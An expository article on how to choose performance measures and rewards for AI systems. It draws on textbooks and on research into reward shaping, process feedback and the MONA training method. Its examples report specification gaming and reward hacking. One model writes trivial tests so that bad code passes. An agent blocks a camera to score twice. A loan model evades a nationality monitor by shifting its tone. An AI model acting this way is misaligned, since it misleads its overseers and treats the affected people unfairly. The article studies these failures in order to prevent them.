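# Choosing a Performance Measure That Reflects What an AI System Is Wanted to Do

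## What is a performance measure, and what do the textbooks advise?

A performance measure is the standard people use to judge how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system has done. For a chess program it might be the share of games won, for a spam filter the number of messages sorted wrongly, and for a robot vacuum cleaner how clean the floor is over the day. Engineers use the measure to compare designs and decide which versions to keep, and they often train the system on a number derived from it. A badly chosen measure can therefore produce a system that scores well but does the wrong thing.

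Two widely used textbooks give brief advice on the choice, though it is hard to put into practice. Russell and Norvig (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a general introduction to the field, advise designers to base the measure on what they want to happen in the world, not on how they think the system should act. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in *Machine Learning Basics*, chapter 5 of their book *Deep Learning*, warn that it is often hard to find a measure that matches the desired behaviour.

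### The basic terms

An agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A robot has cameras and motors, for example, while a software agent reads and writes files and network packets. The environment could in principle be the whole universe, but in chapter 2 of the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig narrow it to the part whose state the designer cares about. The agent's actions cause the environment to go through a sequence of states, and the performance measure is used to evaluate that sequence.

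A performance measure starts outside the agent, in the mind of the designer or the users, and the agent may contain no representation of it. For example, a pocket calculator's square-root function does very well when judged by whether its answers are correct, though nothing in its program represents that standard.

The intended outcome is what the people responsible want to be true in the environment, whether or not anyone can measure it. A metric is a computable number that serves as a performance measure or as part of one. The intended outcome is often hard to observe, so designers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, a theoretical paper from 2026, models the difference between the two with a function r* for the designer's real preferences between outcomes and a function r̂ that only approximates r*. The agent optimises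 r̂.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a simulated cleaning task in which the proxy reward differs from the true reward. The floor has 25 cells, four of them dirty, and a disposal bin in one corner. The agent can carry one unit of dirt at a time to the bin, or it can lay a rug over the dirt. The proxy imitates a cheap sensor and counts the cells that do not register as dirty, so a covered cell counts as much as a clean one. The true reward counts the units of dirt that reach the bin. Counting work done is a risky kind of measure, and it is safe here only because none of the agent's six actions puts dirt back on the floor.

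Two further terms come from the way engineers train systems. A loss function is the quantity that training reduces, and it often differs from the metric by which people judge the finished product. Take a spam filter. Engineers show it messages that people have already labelled and adjust its internal numbers to bring the loss down. A common choice of loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the filter gave to the correct label. Suppose the filter treats anything above a probability of 0.5 as spam, and a spam message comes in:

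| Probability the filter gives to "spam" | Decision | Errors | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | lets it through | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.51 | catches it | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | catches it | 0 | 0.01 |

Between the first row and the second, the decision flips but the loss hardly changes. Between the second and the third, the loss falls almost to zero but nothing changes for the user. The loss suits training because it responds smoothly to every small adjustment, while the error count stays flat and then jumps. But people who run a mail service care about errors rather than average logarithms, or better, about a weighted total in which blocking a genuine message counts for more than admitting junk. *Practical methodology*, chapter 11 of *Deep Learning*, notes that the metrics for a complete application usually differ from the function used in training.

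The other training term belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. A reward function gives a number for each step of the system's interaction with its environment. The return is the sum of those rewards over a whole course of events, often with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017) sets γ to 0.8 in a worked example, so a reward loses about half its weight if it comes three steps later (0.8³ = 0.512). The paper also notes that rewards that produce the right behaviour in one environment may need new values in another, so engineers sometimes have to try several reward functions and repeat the learning each time.

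Whether the return is the performance measure depends on where the rewards come from. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) considers a designer who has a goal in mind for a separate learning agent. A reward function then captures the goal only if ranking the agent's possible policies (its rules for choosing actions) by expected long-run total reward matches the designer's own ranking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) defines performance as expected return under r*, the designer's true reward function, rather than under the approximation the agent received. This expectation averages over everything the designer is still unsure of, including r*, so the measure evaluates a way of designing agents more than any single agent.

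Part of the confusion between these words is historical. Economists maximise utility, statisticians minimise a loss, control engineers minimise a cost, and operations researchers maximise a sum of rewards. In chapter 1 of the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig treat all of these as examples of one scheme, in which people supply an objective and the machine pursues it.

### Russell and Norvig: from a footnote to a rule

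The advice about the environment took some time to reach its present form. In *Intelligent Agents*, chapter 2 of the first edition, Russell and Norvig (1995) insisted on an objective measure imposed by outside observers. They rejected asking the agent how happy it is with its own performance because some agents could not answer and others would delude themselves, as people do when they fail to get something and decide they never wanted it.

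Their example was an agent that vacuums a dirty floor. They wrote that a plausible measure would be the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift, and that a more sophisticated one would also account for electricity use and noise. They added that it matters when performance is measured, because a score taken after the first hour favours an agent that starts fast and then does little.

A footnote warns that "you often get what you ask for." A clever agent scored by how much dirt it cleans up will carry in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and get a good mark. This is a flaw in the measure that the main text has just called plausible. People might still choose that measure because the weight of the dirt is easier to find out than how clean the floor is, which is what they really want to know.

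By the third edition, published in 2010, the point had moved into the body of chapter 2, *Intelligent Agents*. The agent now cleans up dirt, dumps it on the floor and cleans it up again, rather than bringing dirt in from outside. Russell and Norvig suggest a better measure would give one point for each clean square at each time step, perhaps with a penalty for electricity and noise. They draw the general rule that designers should choose measures "according to what one actually wants to be achieved in the environment", and not according to "how one thinks the agent should behave". The quotations are from the fourth edition, which words the rule at slightly greater length.

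The third edition also argues bluntly that the measure should evaluate states of the environment, not of the agent, because an agent whose success depended on its own opinion could become perfectly rational just by deluding itself. The corresponding section of the fourth edition omits this passage, although the definition there still refers to environment states.

### The vacuum cleaner over ten steps

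A small calculation shows how much the two measures can differ. A floor has two squares, A and B, each holding one unit of dirt, and the cleaner starts on A with ten steps to use. At each step it can suck up dirt, move to the other square or rest, and for this example it can also dump one unit of collected dirt on its current square. The first measure counts units of dirt collected. The second counts the clean squares after every action and adds up the ten counts.

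| Plan | Dirt collected | Clean-square points |
|---|---|---|
| Suck, move, suck, then rest for seven steps | 2 | 18 |
| Suck and dump on square A, five times over | 5 | 5 |
| Suck, move, suck, then dump and suck three times, then rest | 5 | 15 |

The cleaner in the first row has one clean square after each of its first two steps and two after each of the other eight, so it scores 1 + 1 + 16 = 18 points. The cleaner in the second row never visits B. It has one clean square after each suck and none after each dump, so it scores 5 points.

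Each of these two plans is the best possible under one of the measures. No plan can collect more than 5 units in ten steps, because after every suck the cleaner must move or dump dirt before it can suck up more. No plan can earn more than 18 points, because the cleaner must spend a step getting to B. So the agent in the second row produces a bad result even though it does as well as possible on the measure it was given.

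The cleaner in the third row collects 5 units, the same as the one in the second row, but its floor is far cleaner for most of the time. The faulty measure scores the two equally because it counts only the dirt collected and includes no information about the state of the floor. Which of the two plans training produces would be a matter of chance or convenience.

In reinforcement learning terms, the number of clean squares after each step could be the reward, and 18 would then be the undiscounted return. Small additions to the measure can change which agent is best. A cleaner that shuttles back and forth once both squares are clean also earns 18 points. If the measure subtracts a point for each move, that cleaner's eight moves reduce its score to 10, while the cleaner that moves only once scores 17.

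So far the starting state has been fixed, and a designer usually does not know it. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, give a formal version that handles this. They define a utility function U that assigns a number to each complete history of environment states. The function is external to the agent, and it defines the problem that the designer has to solve. The value of an agent in one environment is the utility of the history it generates there. Where several environments are possible, one multiplies each value by the probability of that environment and adds up the results:

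V = Σ p(E) · U(history of the agent in E)

Suppose each of the two squares is as likely to be dirty as clean, and consider a cleaner that sucks when its square is dirty and otherwise moves. Over ten steps it scores 18 points if both squares start dirty, 19 if only B does, 20 if only A does and 20 if neither does, for an average of 19.25. A rational agent, in Russell and Norvig's definition, chooses the actions with the highest expected score given what it has perceived and what it knows, whether or not it turns out to be lucky. This cleaner gets full marks when both squares start clean, even though it does no cleaning, because the points are for having clean squares rather than for the work of cleaning them.

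Even the better measure, which adds up clean squares over time, can give the same total to an agent that does a mediocre job all day and to one that cleans energetically but takes long breaks. Russell and Norvig call the choice between the two agents a deep philosophical question, compare it to the choice between a safe, dull life and a reckless one, and leave it as an exercise for the reader.

### Wiener's warning and King Midas

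In the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig follow their advice on designing a good measure with a warning, now in the same chapter, that the designer may well get it wrong. They also connect the vacuum cleaner example to a much older worry.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised this worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He compared machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. One of his examples is W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Another is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner may go bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener advised making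 sure beforehand that a machine's goal is "the purpose which we really desire" and not just a colourful imitation of it.

Wiener attached a condition to this, and the textbook's shortened quotation leaves out most of it. He was writing about machines that people cannot efficiently interfere with, because the action is so fast and irrevocable that they lack the information to step in before it is over. A wrong purpose does less harm where somebody can see the trouble and stop the machine in time. In the bottle factory, the program has the wrong objective, and the owner learns of the trouble half a year late.

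In chapter 1, Russell and Norvig say that a bad objective is easy to fix in a laboratory or a simulator, where one can reset the system, correct the objective and try again. Once a system is at work in the world, a reset does not undo the consequences of its mistakes, and they expect those consequences to be worse the more intelligent the system is. They call this difficulty the King Midas problem, after the legendary king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and regretted it when he touched his food, drink and family. They add in a footnote that he would have done better to include an "undo" button and a "pause" button in his wish.

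The fourth edition acknowledges that most of the book still assumes designers can specify the measure correctly, because almost all the research it surveys rests on that assumption. But it adds that no designer can anticipate every user's preferences (one taxi passenger wants a leisurely ride and the next a quick one), so some agents may need to start out uncertain about the measure and learn more about it as they go.

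### Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville: two reasons why the choice is hard

*Deep Learning* includes the performance measure in its definition of machine learning, so without a measure one cannot say whether a program has learned anything. Goodfellow and colleagues take the definition from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who published it in 1997. Under this definition, a program learns from experience E, with respect to a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at those tasks, as measured by P, improves with E.

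For tasks such as sorting images into categories, the usual P is accuracy, the proportion of examples for which the program gives the correct output, or the error rate, the proportion for which it gives an incorrect one. (The error rate is also called the expected 0-1 loss, so the word "loss" does not always refer to training.) Engineers compute either measure on a test set, a collection of examples kept out of the training data, to find out how well the system will do on new cases.

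All this can look straightforward and objective. The authors give two reasons why it often is not.

Sometimes it is unclear what to measure. A system that transcribes sequences, such as the house numbers in street photographs, could be scored only on whole numbers or given partial credit when one digit is wrong. If it reads each digit correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets a whole four-digit number right only about 81% of the time. For a system that predicts quantities, the choice depends on whether frequent medium-sized mistakes are worse than rare large ones. Suppose one model is off by 2 on each of ten predictions, and another is exact on nine and off by 10 on the last. The second model has the lower average error, at 1 against 2, but the first has the lower average squared error, at 4 against 10, because squaring penalises large mistakes more heavily. Goodfellow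 and colleagues say that such choices depend on the application.

In other cases, people know what they want to measure, but measuring it is impractical. The book's example is density estimation, in which a model learns how probable each possible piece of data is. The natural score is the average log-probability the model assigns to real examples. But many of the best models represent probabilities only implicitly, and computing the actual probability of a given example is intractable. The designer then has to approximate the ideal measure or find another that still serves the purpose. Russell and Norvig's first-edition footnote gives an example of the same problem, in which a floor's cleanliness is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt.

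*Practical methodology* advises starting a project by choosing an error metric and a target value for it, both based on the problem the application is meant to solve. A target is needed because most applications cannot achieve zero error, since the inputs may not contain enough information or the thing predicted may be partly random. Academic researchers can take a target from published results on the same benchmark. For a product, the target is the error rate at which it becomes safe, cost-effective or attractive to customers. For the system that read house numbers from Google's Street View photographs, the goal was to match human accuracy, about 98%, while giving an answer for 95% of the photographs. The numbers were going onto a map, and a wrong address makes a map worse, so a metric that gave credit for getting three digits out of four right would have been of little use.

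Goodfellow and colleagues also advise a team to choose its metric early and then concentrate on improving it, since otherwise the team may be unable to tell whether a change to the system is progress. This is sensible engineering, but it makes choosing the wrong metric more harmful.

The two books agree that a system's purpose should determine its measure and that people easily get the measure wrong, but they apply measures to different things. Russell and Norvig grade a course of events that the agent helps bring about, so a cleaning agent can raise its score by dumping dirt and cleaning it up again. Goodfellow and colleagues mostly grade answers to a fixed set of held-out examples, although they also mention click-through rates and user surveys. Misreading a house number does not change the next photograph, and the usual failure is that the metric ranks two models in the wrong order for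 the job. Russell and Norvig also warn against scoring how the agent ought to behave, while Goodfellow and colleagues ask for a measure that fits the desired behaviour. These positions conflict less than they appear to, because when the whole task is to give an answer, the right behaviour and the wanted result are nearly the same. Whether the task is only to give an answer can depend on how broadly it is defined, as in Russell and Norvig's example of medical diagnosis. Picking a disease from a list of symptoms is a single answer, but a system that also orders tests and follows the treatment is acting on a patient whose condition next week depends partly on what it chose today.

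## Should a measure score results or the way the system behaves?

Russell and Norvig advise scoring what happens in the environment, because a rule about how a system should behave contains the designer's belief about what leads to success, and that belief may be false. A measure that rewards vacuuming in straight lines, for example, penalises a cleaning robot that has found a quicker way to clean the floor. Even if the belief is true, the system may earn a high score without producing the intended result, as when a robot rewarded for collecting dirt dumps it out and collects it again. Scoring results lets the system choose its methods, and it may find better ones than the designer knows.

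Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give nearly the same advice in their textbook on reinforcement learning. In a passage that Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) quote in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, they warn against using rewards to teach the agent methods the designer already knows. A chess program, for instance, should be rewarded for winning and not for taking pieces, because it might otherwise find a way to take pieces but lose the game. They suggest putting knowledge about methods into the agent's starting policy or its first estimates of how good each position is.

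### Rewards for progress

The advice is hard to follow in training, because results can be rare. An agent that begins by acting at random may never reach a distant goal, and if it is rewarded only for reaching that goal, it has nothing to learn from. So engineers often add rewards for behaviour they think leads to success, a practice called reward shaping.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) describe the best-known failure of this practice in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting rewards on the part of each circle that led towards the goal (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides on *Policy invariance under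 reward transformations*). Marklund and colleagues describe a similar case from 2016, in which a boat in a racing game earned rewards for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle through the same few targets and never finished the lap.

Klassen reduces the bicycle problem to a line of four squares with a goal beyond the last one. Each move between squares costs 1 point, and the final move into the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer might add 3 points for every move towards the goal. A safer version also takes away 3 points for every move back. Here are the totals for an agent that starts on the square farthest from the goal:

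| Route | Original reward | +3 for moves forward | +3 forward, −3 back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One step back on the way | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten steps back on the way | 77 | 116 | 86 |

Under the original reward, the agent loses 2 points for every step back, because it has to make up the lost ground. With the bonus for moves forward, it gains 1 point each time it steps back and then forward again, so it scores highest by doing this forever and never arriving. If each move back instead loses the bonus that a move forward earns, every route scores exactly 9 points more than under the original reward, so the straight route is best again.

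### The 1999 theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found the general form of this repair. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can express how promising the state looks. The shaping reward for going from state s to state s′ is then

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor of the task. In the example γ is 1, the four squares have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. The theorem is that adding F to the rewards leaves the best policies exactly as they were, whatever potentials the designer picks.

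The reason is that the terms cancel along a path. Suppose an agent goes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. With the usual discounting, its three shaping rewards contribute

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

Each positive term reappears with a minus sign on the next line, so the sum is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After n steps it is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as n grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent can't choose where it starts, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and their ranking stays the same. The agent earns nothing extra by going round a loop, because it ends in the state where it began.

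With discounting, designers should give the task's end state a potential of zero, because otherwise the leftover would depend on how long the agent took to get there. Without discounting, the theorem assumes that every policy eventually reaches the same end state, so the leftover is the same for all of them (9 points in the example).

Klassen also explains the proof in terms of single decisions. Shaping lowers the long-run value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action there is still the best. The same equation holds for any policy, so a policy close to the best under the shaped rewards is equally close under the original ones.

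Ng, Harada and Russell showed that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other change to the rewards, except rescaling them, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. Klassen points out that the ideal Φ(s) would be the return that the best policy can still earn from s. The designer rarely knows that number but can estimate it. In one of the 1999 experiments, an agent crossed a grid in which its moves went as intended 80% of the time. Dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 gave a rough count of the steps left, and the potential was minus that count. Such potentials substantially reduced learning time.

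A designer can therefore give the agent a hint about how to reach the goal without making the hint part of the goal. A poor choice of Φ may slow learning, but it does not change which policy is best.

### Treating a means as an end

The same guess about promising states can do great harm when it enters the reward in the ordinary way, as points for being in a state. Marklund and colleagues show this with an environment of only three states:

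- The common state has a reward of 0. If the agent chooses to move, it gets out with a small probability ε at each step and otherwise remains.
- The intermediate state has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there as long as it likes or move on to the goal.
- The goal has a large reward, M. The agent cannot stay there and goes back to the common state at the next step.

Performance is the average reward per step over the long run. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves spends about 100 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns 99 points every 102 steps, an average of 0.97, which is the best possible. The worst possible average is −1, which an agent gets by going to the intermediate state and staying there.

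Now suppose the designer knows that the intermediate state leads to the goal and gives that state a small positive reward. Marklund and colleagues use M/20, which is 5 points here. An agent that always moves now earns 105 points every 102 steps, or 1.03 per step. An agent that stays in the intermediate state earns 5 per step, almost five times as much, even though staying is the worst possible plan for reaching the goal. In this example, any reward above about 0.99 for the intermediate state would keep the agent there, and that threshold is less than a hundredth of the reward for the goal.

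To state the result in general, one needs a definition of the mistake. The value V\* of a state is the total future reward, relative to the long-run average, that an agent can expect from there if it acts as well as possible. In the example, with the value of the common state set to 0, the numbers are:

| State | True reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 97.1 |
| Goal | 100 | 99.0 |

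The intermediate state has nearly as high a value as the goal because it is one step away from it. A reward function r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β if, after any rescaling or shift, it equals

(1 − β)r + βV\*

with β above 0 and at most 1. In the example, a mixture with 3% value gives the intermediate state about 1.9 points, and the agent stays there.

The theorem assumes that β never falls below some fixed level β\*, however small. Then for every large enough M and small enough ε, any policy that is best under r̂ earns a true average of −1. The proof uses ε < β\*/3 and M > 9/β\*². These bounds are sufficient but not necessary, since the example with 3% violates both and still fails.

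The theorem covers only this three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general one to later work. They expect other environments to be sensitive to the mistake if high rewards are available only in states the agent cannot visit often, and if the agent can often visit low-reward states on the way to them. They also concede that real reward functions are unlikely to fit their definition of conflation exactly.

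Engineers can end up with a mistaken reward even when they don't write it by hand. They often have people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, then fit a reward function that predicts which clip a person will choose. The usual method assumes that people choose by the rewards within each clip, but people also care about the situation at the end of it. A woman who orders vegetables instead of ice cream may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to stay healthy. An assistant that sees only her order cannot tell which.

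Marklund and colleagues model a person who adds the value of the last state to the rewards along the way. They prove that, with unlimited data, the usual method learns V\* up to a constant if each comparison is between two single moves from the same state and the comparisons link all the states. This is conflation to degree 1, and in the three-state environment it produces the worst possible policy whenever M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is barely more than 1 for a small ε. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

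Some evidence of this outside the model comes from a 2018 experiment on Atari games with learned rewards. An agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge* had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely because the learned reward function gave it points for being about to succeed. Marklund and colleagues add a hypothetical case of an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients practise resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A system rewarded for each short success could keep a patient at one minute forever, since a cured patient leaves and the rewards stop.

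Both results concern the designer's estimate of how promising each state is. V\* is the ideal choice of potential, because the agent earns the increase in V\* when it moves to a more promising state and loses the same amount when it falls back. It works very badly as a reward, because the agent earns it again at every step it stays put. A designer can make this mistake while following the wording of Russell and Norvig's rule, since the top rung of the ladder is also a state of the environment. To avoid it, the designer has to ask whether people want the state for itself or for what it leads to.

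### When results are a poor teacher

So far the argument favours scoring results, but results are sometimes too late, too rare or too hard to see. A therapist's success may take a year to show. In a long piece of reasoning, one mistake can spoil the answer, and the answer alone does not show where the mistake was. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that a language model that learns only from the correctness of complete responses may, in the worst case, need a number of trials that grows exponentially with their length. Checking each part as the model produces it can remove that exponential growth. For example, suppose a solution has 100 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.9. A complete attempt succeeds about once in 38,000 tries. If someone checks every step and the model can repeat the ones it gets wrong, it needs about 111 single-step tries on average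 to finish.

A system can also get the right result for the wrong reasons. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. They trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on GSM8K, a standard collection of school mathematics problems. With outcome-based feedback, the model learned only from whether its final answer was correct. With process-based feedback, it learned from worked solutions written by people or from human judgements of each step. The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a correctly answered problem had a "trace error", meaning at least one wrong step in the solution.

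Final-answer error rates were similar, at 23.5% with outcome feedback and 22.3% with worked solutions. They fell to 16.6% and 14.8% when a second model helped to pick the best of 96 attempts. The difference was larger in trace error, the share of correctly answered problems with faulty reasoning, which was 12.4% for the best model trained on final answers alone and 3.8% for the best process-based model. A tutoring program with the higher rate would give pupils a faulty explanation for about one in eight of the problems it solved. However, the human raters often disagreed. The rates are 2.1% and 0.5% counting only mistakes that both raters saw, and 22.8% and 7.1% counting mistakes that either saw.

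Uesato and colleagues also found that the two kinds of feedback overlap more than they seem to. They trained a scoring model to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be correct. Its predictions agreed more closely with human judgements of the steps than with the final results it was trained on. When they used its scores as rewards, trace error fell to 5.5% without any human labels for steps.

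*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) later took this much further. In it, a model with 4 billion parameters reads a solution, reasons about it, marks each step as right or wrong and then judges the final answer. It earns a reward only if that last judgement is correct. Checking the steps carefully helps it judge the answer, so it gets better at checking steps too. After training on 3,200 solutions, it scored 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding faulty steps. It beat all the specially trained step-checkers in the comparison, as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 working from instructions alone, though OpenAI's much older o1-mini scored higher. So at least in mathematics, where people can easily check the answer, engineers can often use data about results to train a model that judges the process.

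Such a judge makes mistakes of its own. *VeriGate* (2026) reports that, for current reasoning models, checking the final answer is reliable but gives little information, while a learned judge of steps gives plenty of it but may have biases that the model in training can exploit. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) adds that feedback on steps can lead to needlessly long chains of reasoning if nothing limits the whole. The textbook example has the same problem, except that its measure counts dirt instead of steps.

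### MONA: approval of each step

Letting a system learn from results may also be dangerous. An agent that learns whatever raises its score over a long course of events may learn a strategy that its overseers do not understand and would not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposed a training method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", that avoids this by relying on judgements of behaviour.

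An ordinary reinforcement learning agent picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected later rewards. A MONA agent replaces the expected later rewards with approval, an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent still acts with the future in mind, but the foresight comes from the overseer. The agent gains nothing by setting up a trick at one step that brings reward at another, unless the overseer already approves of the set-up.

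In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. An automatic judge scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, followed by bad programs that passed them. It had a high measured return but scored poorly on a separate set of good tests. A model trained with a method called MONA had the same rewards at each step, but its later success did not count towards its choice of tests. This model did better on the good tests, despite a lower measured return. The researchers ran each method ten times.

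The ordinary agent in this experiment also had a reward for each step, and it still learned to cheat. Scoring behaviour therefore doesn't prevent cheating if each step's score is added to the later results, because training will favour behaviour that seems good and also brings a high result later.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent acts optimally if the approval for an action equals the value, under the best possible policy, of the state it leads to. In the intermediate state of the three-state environment, staying leads to a value of 97.1 and moving on leads to 99.0, so the agent moves on. It chooses correctly using the same numbers that led the ordinary agent to fail, because it compares them once and never adds them up over time.

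The method then depends entirely on the overseer's judgement, which must not use the actual results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened after a frozen copy of the model completed the task, the cheating came back. The method also doesn't prevent single-step actions that look good but are bad, such as telling users what they want to hear. And it gives up excellent strategies that no overseer would recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the 37th move in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder. In early 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because they thought developers could manage those systems' risks by monitoring.

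*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested MONA with a learned model as the overseer. It used the task from the original work, in which an agent on a small grid should push one box into a hole but can block the camera that watches the hole and score twice. In the data the DeepMind group released, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases and to the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. The best of Heath's learned overseers also allowed no cheating, but the agent did the job only 11.9% of the time. That agent had 1,536 steps of training, against about a million in the original, so it had probably not learned enough to do much of anything, including cheat. It is not yet known whether a learned overseer would still prevent cheating under full training.

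### Conduct that matters for itself

The arguments for process feedback so far treat good behaviour as a means to good results or a sign of them. A stronger objection to the textbook rule is that people want some conduct, and forbid other conduct, whatever the results. A taxi that runs a red light on an empty street delivers its passenger sooner and hurts nobody, but it has broken the law. A lie may wrong the person who hears it even if it leaves everyone better off.

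A measure that scores results can also penalize forbidden conduct, because it evaluates the whole sequence of environment states and not just the last one. A taxi passing a red light is part of that sequence. In *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig's measure for an automated taxi includes a legal trip and as few traffic violations as possible, along with speed, comfort and profit. Formally, this works for any conduct that shows up in the sequence, since the designer can give a low score to every sequence that contains it.

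Some conduct does not show up in results. Whether a false statement is a lie or an honest mistake depends on what the speaker believed, which cannot be determined from any record of the outside world. Discrimination raises a similar problem, which Farquhar and colleagues encountered in another experiment. A language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor deducted points if the rewritten text mentioned nationality.

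Ordinary training reduced the penalties almost to zero, but the model still made better decisions than it could have without knowing nationality. It described the same finances more or less favorably depending on where the applicant came from. For a Welsh woman with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it praised her "very low debt-to-income ratio", while for an otherwise identical English woman it expressed concern about how little she had left to spend. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality on applications, which greatly reduced the model's score after ordinary training but made no difference under MONA.

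The model probably had a habit of not mentioning nationality before this training began, so the penalty may not have taught it to hide what it was doing. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still left them out and used the tone. Whatever the cause, the model followed the rule as the monitor applied it while breaking the rule that people cared about.

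No single application in this experiment would reveal the fault, because unequal treatment depends on what the model would have done with a different applicant. A designer can make the comparison between applicants part of what happens in the test by including matched pairs, but this takes deliberate work and starts from a rule about how the model should decide.

Writing a prohibition into a score as a penalty also lets the system break it whenever doing so gains more points than it loses. Suppose the taxi gets 1 point for each minute it saves and loses 5 for each red light it runs. It will run a light to save six minutes. If the measure instead deducts 5 points for every violation by any driver, the taxi can gain by illegally blocking a junction to stop two other drivers from running the light. Most people think a law or a right limits what an agent itself may do, so a measure that reflects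 this has to record who did what. Such a measure scores the system's behaviour, even if the designer describes it as scoring the environment.

So the rule does not hold as a ban on scoring behaviour, but designers can use it to check each item in a measure by asking whether people would still want that item if it turned out not to help. If a designer wants a taxi to keep to the speed limit only because speeding causes crashes, then crashes belong in the measure, and speed is at most a hint for training or a stand-in while crashes are too rare to count. If the designer wants the taxi to keep to the limit because it is the law, speeding belongs in the measure, even on an empty road.

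## How can several aims be combined into one number?

After a designer chooses which items belong in a measure, someone still has to decide how much each one counts. The taxi in *Intelligent Agents* should make a safe, fast, legal and comfortable trip and earn as much profit as possible, and Russell and Norvig note that some of these goals conflict. Late braking saves time but frightens passengers. Keeping to every speed limit means fewer fares in a day. Each trip also carries some risk of a crash, which the taxi can rule out only by making no trips.

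Five separate scores may describe the driving well, but they don't determine which of two taxis is better when one is safer and the other is quicker. A training algorithm has to make that comparison repeatedly, so engineers usually give it a single number.

### What a weight commits the designer to

The usual way to get one number is a weighted sum. The designer measures each aim on its own scale, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results:

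G = profit − w₁ × minutes − w₂ × hard stops − w₃ × violations − w₄ × crashes

If profit is in dollars, each weight is a price in dollars. If a minute of delay costs $0.50 and a crash costs $1,000, one crash is as bad as 2,000 minutes of delay. A faster driving style that saves two minutes a trip but causes one extra crash every 1,500 trips would raise the score, because it saves $1,500 worth of time for each $1,000 crash. Few people would agree to that exchange if asked directly, but the two weights imply it.

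A weighted sum also assumes that the weights stay the same whatever happens on the trip. The fortieth minute of delay lowers the score as much as the first, and a quick trip earns its bonus even if it ends in a collision. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of the problem. A natural score for progress is the share of the route that the taxi covers. One taxi always stops halfway. Another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average 50%, but the researchers would much rather have the second for their own commutes.

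One suggestion is to convert every item into money, based on what people would pay for it, so that the items can be added without weights. Governments already do this for deaths. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure it derives from small reductions in risk spread over many people. If passengers' time is worth $20 an hour, one death counts as much as 580,000 hours of delay. People can dispute both figures, as well as whose willingness to pay should count, but the figures are stated openly, unlike weights that an engineer has adjusted until the car seems to drive well.

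### The crash rate that a measure accepts

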